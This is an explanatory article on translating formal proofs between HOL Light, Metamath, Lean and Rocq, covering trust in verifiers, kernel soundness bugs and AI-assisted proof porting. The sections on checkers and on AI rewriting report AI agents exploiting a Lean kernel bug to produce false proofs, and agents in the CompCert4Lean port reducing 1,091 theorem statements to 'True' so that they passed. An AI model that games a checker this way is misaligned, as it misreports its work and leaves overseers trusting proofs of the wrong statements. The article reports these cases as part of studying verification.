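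In the same message, Carneiro sketched an improvement on the original translation. ZFC needs replacement to prove that V_{ω+ω} exists, but a single HOL proof mentions only finitely many types. So the new version starts with bool and ind, forms function sets a fixed number of times, and assumes a choice function on the results. Zermelo set theory can prove that all these sets exist, and the axiom of choice removes the assumption at the end. Someone who doubts replacement could therefore still accept a HOL proof translated this way.

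### What a translated proof still asks a reader to trust

If someone finished the converter and used it to turn a HOL Light theorem into a set.mm proof that a Metamath verifier accepts, the reader would no longer have to trust HOL Light's kernel, the code that exports the OpenTheory article, or the converter. The verifier would reject any proof in which one of them had introduced an invalid step.

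The reader still has to trust the ZFC axioms and check that the proof uses no others. A carelessly written converter could turn an article's unproved assumptions into new axioms. The check is easy because Metamath tracks the axioms each theorem depends on.

The verifier might also have bugs. In November 2022, Giotto (2022), in *Strange behaviour of Metamath*, described a faulty proof that the original Metamath program had failed to flag. Another user ran the Python verifier on the same file, and it rejected the proof. More recently, a verifier written by OpenAI's coding agent accepted a one-step "proof" of an arbitrary formula, according to the mailing-list thread *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily* (2025). Running several verifiers helps with such bugs, though they all depend on compilers, operating systems and hardware.

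Even a correct verifier does not check that the database's grammar is unambiguous. Metamath treats formulas as strings of symbols, which is safe only if each string has one reading. Carneiro gives the example of ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥. Read as ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥), it is easy to prove. But it can also be read as (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, and since ⊥ → ⊥ is provable, that reading lets one infer ⊥. The grammar of set.mm is known to be unambiguous, but no algorithm can decide whether every grammar is, so a converter that adds notation must do so in a way that clearly avoids ambiguity.

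Definitions are a bigger worry for this translation, because HOL Light's library has so many of them and set.mm, like hol.mm, treats them as axioms. A tool can check that set.mm's definitions follow a safe pattern, but the Metamath specification doesn't require this, and only one of the 17 verifiers Carneiro knew of in 2019 did it. (Metamath Zero builds in both definitions and unambiguous parsing.)

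Finally, the reader has to check that the translated theorem is the intended one, since a converter with a bug could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Even with a correct converter, a translated Prime Number Theorem would be about the model's version of HOL Light's natural numbers, which aren't the same sets as set.mm's natural numbers. Connecting the two is a separate job, which Carneiro left for a possible "part III".

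### Checking one proof and proving the logic sound

Theorem 3.1 states that no HOL derivation can reach ⊥ unless ZFC is inconsistent. This is a result about the logic, and it doesn't establish that the HOL Light program implements that logic correctly. A successful check of a translated proof verifies only one theorem, but that verification remains valid even if HOL Light has bugs or Theorem 3.1 contains a mistake.

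For example, Carneiro's written proof doesn't address the condition missing from `inst`. Building the converter would have exposed the mistake, because it requires proving the translated `inst` as a theorem of set.mm, and the version without the condition can't be proved there unless ZFC is inconsistent.

One can also prove properties of the program itself. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues used the proof assistant HOL4 to verify the rules of HOL Light's kernel. Their model is much like Carneiro's, with types as non-empty sets and function types as sets of all functions. They assume only that the sets satisfy Zermelo's axioms, without fixing a particular universe such as V_{ω+ω}. They proved that every sequent the rules can derive is true in all models of its theory, and that HOL's rules for definitions preserve consistency. Then they produced a version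 of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a formally defined meaning, and proved that this version follows the verified rules.

This goes well beyond Theorem 3.1, whose proof is informal and leaves the safety of definitions to outside checks. But HOL4 also implements higher-order logic, so by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that logic consistent. Kumar and colleagues therefore proved consistency outright only for HOL without the axiom of infinity. For full HOL, they had to assume that their set theory contains an infinite set. Their result also depends on HOL4, which no one had verified. A translated proof would give less general assurance, but a reader could check it without trusting any HOL system.

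Lean got a kernel of this kind in 2026. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura 2026), Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent relative to set theory, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof follows Carneiro's set-theoretic model of Lean's logic. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how people used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out that November.

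### Does a second checker catch kernel bugs?

Lean needed better checkers in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 from any positive integer if you keep halving even numbers and replacing odd n with 3n + 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof only because it did not check some arguments in certain type definitions.

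A week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, accepted the proof too. Lean's creator, de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that nanoda did check those arguments, but had an unrelated bug that the proof also exploited. Its developers had already fixed that bug, so the up-to-date version had neither flaw. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since fooling both programs took two separate bugs.

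Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He considers stored proofs a waste of memory, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, because their logics are so small. If he is right, HOL Light is one of the systems that least needs an independent check like Carneiro's.

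Three weeks later there was better evidence that second checkers help. The 21 August release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug in how the kernel stored the results of earlier equality tests, which could make a later result depend on the order of the tests. An OpenAI agent used the bug to build two false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. This only partly answers Paulson, since OpenAI had already found the bug by other means. The same notes describe another false proof, based on a different bug, that nanoda accepted.

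Nanoda implements the same complicated logic as Lean's kernel, so both programs can implement the same rule incorrectly. A shared error of this kind is less likely with Carneiro's translation, because a Metamath verifier doesn't implement HOL's rules. A false HOL Light theorem would pass only if the verifier accepted a set.mm proof of it, which would require a separate bug in the verifier if the axioms and definitions are sound.

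## Later translations between systems, and the problem of matching definitions

To use a translated Prime Number Theorem in set.mm, someone would first have to prove that the natural numbers in Carneiro's model behave like set.mm's own, and then do the same for the real numbers, primes, logarithms and limits. This work is called alignment, and it is the "part III" that Carneiro left undone.

### How set.mm got the Prime Number Theorem

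Carneiro eventually proved the Prime Number Theorem directly in Metamath, without using translation, on 1 June 2016, four months after the journal published his translation paper. On 12 May he had proved Dirichlet's theorem, which states that if a and N have no common factor, the sequence a, a + N, a + 2N, … contains infinitely many primes. In *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016), he describes writing both proofs alone in about seven weeks, mostly from a textbook by Shapiro.

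Carneiro also used a different proof of the Prime Number Theorem from the one in HOL Light. In 2009 Harrison had formalized the original argument from 1896, which uses complex analysis. Because set.mm still lacked basic results in that field, such as Cauchy's theorem, Carneiro chose the "elementary" proof that Selberg found in 1949. It uses the function ψ(x), the sum of log p over all prime powers pᵏ ≤ x with k ≥ 1. The Prime Number Theorem is equivalent to the claim that ψ(x) − x becomes negligible compared with x as x grows. Selberg's method takes a bound of the form |ψ(x) − x| ≤ ax, valid for large x, and improves a to a − ca³, where c is a fixed constant. Repeating this step makes a tend to zero.

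Translating Harrison's proof would also have brought Cauchy's theorem into set.mm, although only for the model's complex numbers. But finishing the converter and aligning everything the two theorems mention would probably have taken longer than the seven weeks one expert spent.

### From Metamath to Lean

Carneiro did get translation working in the opposite direction, from Metamath through Metamath Zero (MM0) to Lean and OpenTheory.

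The step from Metamath to MM0 is mostly cosmetic, apart from what Carneiro calls unbundling. In Metamath, x and y can stand for the same variable unless a distinct variable condition forbids it. The set.mm axiom ∃x x = y therefore bundles two facts. It says that something equals y when x and y are different variables, and it becomes ∃x x = x, or "something equals itself", when they are the same. MM0 always treats x and y as different, so the translator has to produce two theorems. Three variables give 5 cases and five give 52, but Carneiro notes that the number of theorems doesn't grow this way in practice, because people rarely write theorems that bundle many variables.

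The next step is to express MM0 formulas in HOL. For example, one of set.mm's rules is "from φ, infer ∀x φ", where φ may depend on x. As Carneiro explained to Perdue, φ becomes a function from sets to truth values, and the rule becomes

(∀x. φ x) ⇒ all (λx. φ x)

Here "all" is set.mm's own quantifier, which is now an ordinary HOL constant.

Lean's logic is strong enough to contain a model of ZFC, so Carneiro could import set.mm's theorems without adding axioms. He tried this with Dirichlet's theorem. The proof is long, but the statement involves only natural numbers, common factors, divisibility, primes and infinite sets, so he had to match only these concepts to Lean's definitions. Concepts used only in the proof, such as logarithms, could stay in their Metamath form.

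To align the natural numbers, Carneiro used a fact that both libraries prove. Given a starting object and a rule for getting from each object to the next, exactly one function on the natural numbers sends 0 to the starting object and follows the rule. The alignment then goes like this:

1. Applied to Lean's numbers, the fact gives a function f into Metamath's numbers that sends 0 to 0 and successors to successors.
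2. Applied to Metamath's numbers, it gives a function g in the other direction.
3. The round trip g(f(n)) also sends 0 to 0 and successors to successors. So does the function that leaves every number unchanged. Only one function can do this, so g(f(n)) = n.
4. The same argument shows that f(g(m)) = m, so f matches the two sets of numbers exactly.

After similar work on the other concepts, Carneiro had a proof of Dirichlet's theorem stated entirely in Lean's own terms.

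*Import of Metamath theorems into Lean* (Monroe, 2021) proposed translating all of set.mm's theorems, over 23,000 of them, for Lean's main library, mathlib. Johan Commelin objected that this would create second copies of the real numbers, groups, vector spaces, topological spaces and so on that didn't work with the existing ones. Carneiro replied that if mathlib was so good, it should be possible to prove that the copies match. Commelin agreed, but thought that adding the theorems without those proofs would fragment the library. Scott Morrison suggested keeping the automatic translation separate and admitting only the theorems whose concepts someone had aligned with mathlib's.

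Someone would still have to align the two libraries and redo parts of the alignment as they changed. Two months earlier, Carneiro had told mrper...@gmail.com that it wasn't clear who should be responsible for this.

### Do translations compose?

Carneiro has a broader reason for building these links, which is to reduce the work needed for proof systems to verify one another. Suppose each of ten systems is to contain a proof that every one of the ten is correct. Writing these separately would take 100 proofs. But a translation from system A to system B turns A's proof of its own correctness into a proof in B, and a translation from B to C then carries it on to C. Ten correctness proofs, one for each system, and ten translations arranged in a ring would therefore be enough.

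Proofs can grow at every translation step. According to Carneiro, his export from MM0 to OpenTheory makes them about 30 times larger because of limitations in OpenTheory's axioms. Two such steps would make a proof 900 times larger. Carneiro criticizes Milawa for the same problem. Jared Davis built this theorem prover from a simple verifier in about a dozen stages, each of which proves the next one correct. Carneiro's objection is that every stage multiplies the size of the proofs, so a proof translated all the way down is too large for the first verifier to check in practice.

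Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, shows how hard even one translation can be. According to Blanqui's *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq* (2024), its parts were originally in Coq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Several researchers tried and failed to translate them all into one system to make sure they fitted together. Carneiro's own attempt, hz-to-mm0, also remained unfinished.

### Rechecking HOL Light proofs in set theory

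Guilloud, Gambhir and colleagues (2024) produced the closest thing to a working version of Carneiro's original project. In *Mechanized HOL Reasoning in Set Theory*, they translated HOL Light proofs into Lisa, a proof assistant based on ZFC. Like Carneiro, they interpret types as sets and functions as sets of ordered pairs.

Lisa uses strict first-order logic, in which only "for all" and "there exists" can bind variables, so it has no way to write λx. x as a term. Guilloud and colleagues name each lambda term and add a hypothesis that defines the name. If x is a truth value, λx. x becomes λ₁, with the hypothesis that λ₁ is a function from {0, 1} to {0, 1} and that λ₁(x) = x for every x in {0, 1}.

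Substitution therefore requires extra proof steps. The translation of λx. y is λ₂ y, where λ₂ is a function that takes y and then x, and returns y. Replacing y with f z gives λ₂ (f z). But translating λx. f z directly gives λ₃ f z, with a new function λ₃ that takes f and z separately. The two results are equal, but a proof of this is required in Lisa every time.

The first 15 named definitions and theorems in HOL Light's library take 1,716 kernel steps. In Lisa they took just over 300,000 steps, about 175 times as many, and this took 93 seconds. Guilloud and colleagues concluded that the overhead was too great for large proofs. If they trusted HOL Light and imported only the statements, they could load the first 70 definitions and theorems in about six seconds, but this gives up the independent check that Carneiro wanted.

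The overhead might be smaller in Metamath, because set.mm has a notation for functions and can express lambda terms directly.

### HOL Light's analysis library in Rocq

The largest of these translations goes from HOL Light to Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Blanqui's tool, hol2dk, modifies HOL Light's kernel to write every proof step to disk. The steps then go into Dedukti, a language for representing proofs from many different logics, and from there into Rocq.

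HOL Light's base library has 2,834 named theorems, and proving them took 14.3 million steps. The count is this high partly because HOL Light defines even "and" in terms of equality, so its kernel has no single rule for getting from "p and q" to p. Blanqui recorded such inferences as single steps, and did the same for the renaming of bound variables, which reduced the total to 8.5 million. He then removed redundant steps, such as combining a = a with a = b to prove a = b. Finally, he deleted steps that no named theorem depended on, including those left over from failed proof attempts, which left 3.4 million.

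HOL Light's analysis library, Multivariate, was too big for Rocq to check in 2024. Blanqui and Gontard (2026), in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, got it through in 21 hours, after splitting up the longest proofs and running more of the work in parallel. The first three rows of this table are from 2024 and the last two from 2026:

| | Base library | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps recorded | 14.3 million | 182 million |
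| Size on disk | 5.5 GB | 120 GB |
| Steps after simplification | 3.4 million | about 74 million |
| Size of the Rocq files | 1 GB | 91 GB |
| Time for Rocq to check them | 10 minutes | 21 hours |

To save memory, each proof file loads only the statements of earlier theorems. According to the tool's documentation, *Export HOL-Light proofs to Dedukti, Lambdapi and Rocq*, separate files declare those statements as axioms. So a reader also has to trust the build scripts to ensure that each axiom has a checked proof.

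Carneiro aligned the statement of Dirichlet's theorem after translating it. Blanqui replaces HOL Light's definitions, including that of the natural numbers, during the translation, so the theorems are about Rocq's own objects from the start. This works because HOL Light introduces each new type through a few axioms, and all later proofs about the type rely only on those axioms. If Rocq's version of the type satisfies them, the proofs remain valid.

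HOL Light builds its natural numbers, num, from the infinite type ind. It picks a function IND_SUC on ind that is one-to-one but misses some value, and a value IND_0 that it misses. Then num is a copy of everything one can reach by starting at IND_0 and applying IND_SUC repeatedly. The function dest_num goes from the copy to the original and mk_num goes back, with two axioms:

- mk_num (dest_num a) = a for every a in num.
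- dest_num (mk_num r) = r exactly when one can reach r from IND_0.

Rocq's natural numbers, nat, consist of 0 and the numbers reached from it by repeatedly applying the successor function S. To replace num with nat, Blanqui defined dest_num 0 as IND_0 and dest_num (S p) as IND_SUC (dest_num p), so that dest_num 2 is IND_SUC (IND_SUC IND_0). He defined mk_num as the inverse and proved both axioms in Rocq.

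Functions on the numbers need aligning too. HOL Light uses its choice operator to define addition as some function that satisfies 0 + n = n and (m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1. Blanqui therefore had to prove that Rocq's addition satisfies both equations and that no other function does. Proofs like these, all written by hand, gave Rocq users 448 lemmas about logic and arithmetic in 2024.

**From 448 lemmas to 20,000 theorems**

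Blanqui and Gontard automated much of this work. One of their procedures handled 71 of the 72 recursive functions they tried, although some still needed extra work by hand. Two other procedures aligned five of six inductive types. Previously, aligning the type of lists alone had taken 50 lines of proof.

Real numbers were harder, because the two systems construct them in different ways. Blanqui and Gontard proved that both constructions give ordered fields in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and then used an existing Rocq proof that any two such fields are isomorphic. Because an isomorphism preserves addition and multiplication, they could then align those operations as well.

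*The HOL-Light library of Multivariate real analysis in Rocq* (2026) presented the resulting library of more than 20,000 theorems in January, along with tools for searching it. The September paper by Blanqui and Gontard adds the automated alignments, a translation of HOL Light's library on logic, and a link to Mathcomp-analysis, a Rocq library with its own definitions. One theorem new to Rocq is the ratio test for the convergence of series. Blanqui and Gontard wrote about 500 lines of alignment proofs to state it in Mathcomp's terms, partly because HOL Light measures vectors by Euclidean length and Mathcomp by the largest coordinate.

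The 20,000 figure overstates what Rocq gained, since many of the theorems duplicate ones it already had. Blanqui and Gontard say it is hard to determine exactly how many are new, but that the new ones are often the hardest to prove. The package contains only definitions and statements, because the proofs are too large to distribute. Users who want to check the proofs have to run a script, which takes several days for Multivariate with Mathcomp loaded.

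The translation also relies on three axioms that Rocq doesn't include by default. Older versions of Rocq were inconsistent with them, and its developers changed the logic in version 8.0 partly to make them usable.

Carneiro's argument about composing translations also holds only partly here, because the alignments, about 8,000 lines in all, are Rocq proofs. A translation to Lean through Dedukti could reuse the translation into Dedukti but would need new alignments.

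### Rewriting proofs with AI

Rule-based translation produces proofs that no one would want to read or edit. An AI model can instead read the original proof and write a new one in the style of the target system.

In *ITPEval*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) tested five models on translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Each model had one attempt per file, and an attempt succeeded only if the target system accepted the whole file. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 57 of 192 attempts on self-contained files, but in only 36 of 696 on files from real libraries. Whether the two systems had similar logics made little difference. The library files were harder because they depend on lemmas and definitions that may have a different name or form in the target library, so the alignment problem affected these models too.

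A few months later, AI agents completed a far larger job. CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source requires. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directing many agents in parallel moved CompCert's core to Lean in about six weeks. The Rocq files they had to port contain 149,038 lines. The agents proved all 4,908 theorems on their list, using no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

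This doesn't contradict the results of Wu and colleagues, who tested older models and did not test agents, which can read error messages and try again. The agents also ported CompCert's own definitions along with its proofs, so they had less need to fit the proofs to an existing library.

The new version is also easier to build on. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve each version of the compiler while keeping its correctness theorem. Test programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, while the improved Rocq version reduced running time by 2.3%. Each version had only one trial, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

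Lean's kernel checks every rewritten proof from scratch, but an AI agent can still produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, just as a faulty converter can.

When agents reviewed the first round of translated statements in CompCert4Lean, they found 1,091 theorems that other agents had reduced to "True". Lean had accepted the files, and would have accepted a one-step proof of each theorem. Wang and colleagues repaired these statements and completed 11 broad rounds of review. They also ran both compilers on 18,807 programs and found that the intermediate code was identical at all nine stages they compared. This is strong evidence that the two versions match, but they have not proved it. Someone who only wants the final guarantee has fewer definitions to compare, because the main theorem depends on the definitions of C and assembly but not on those of the languages in between.

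Wu and colleagues tried to automate this kind of comparison. For each of 322 translated statements that Lean had accepted, they used a limited automatic search to try to prove the translation from a reference version and the reference version from the translation. The search has to be limited because a strong enough prover could derive any true theorem from any other. It succeeded in both directions in 174 cases. In 16, it could only derive the translation from the reference version, which suggests that the translation was weaker. It failed in both directions in the other 132, although some of these may be equivalent statements that the search was too weak to connect.

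A rule-based translation avoids this problem because one argument about the rules covers every statement. One could also combine the two methods by translating the original statement with fixed rules, which takes little work without the proof, and then asking an AI to prove that its own theorem implies the translated one. If the kernel accepted both proofs, the original theorem would hold in the new system even if the AI had worded its version differently.
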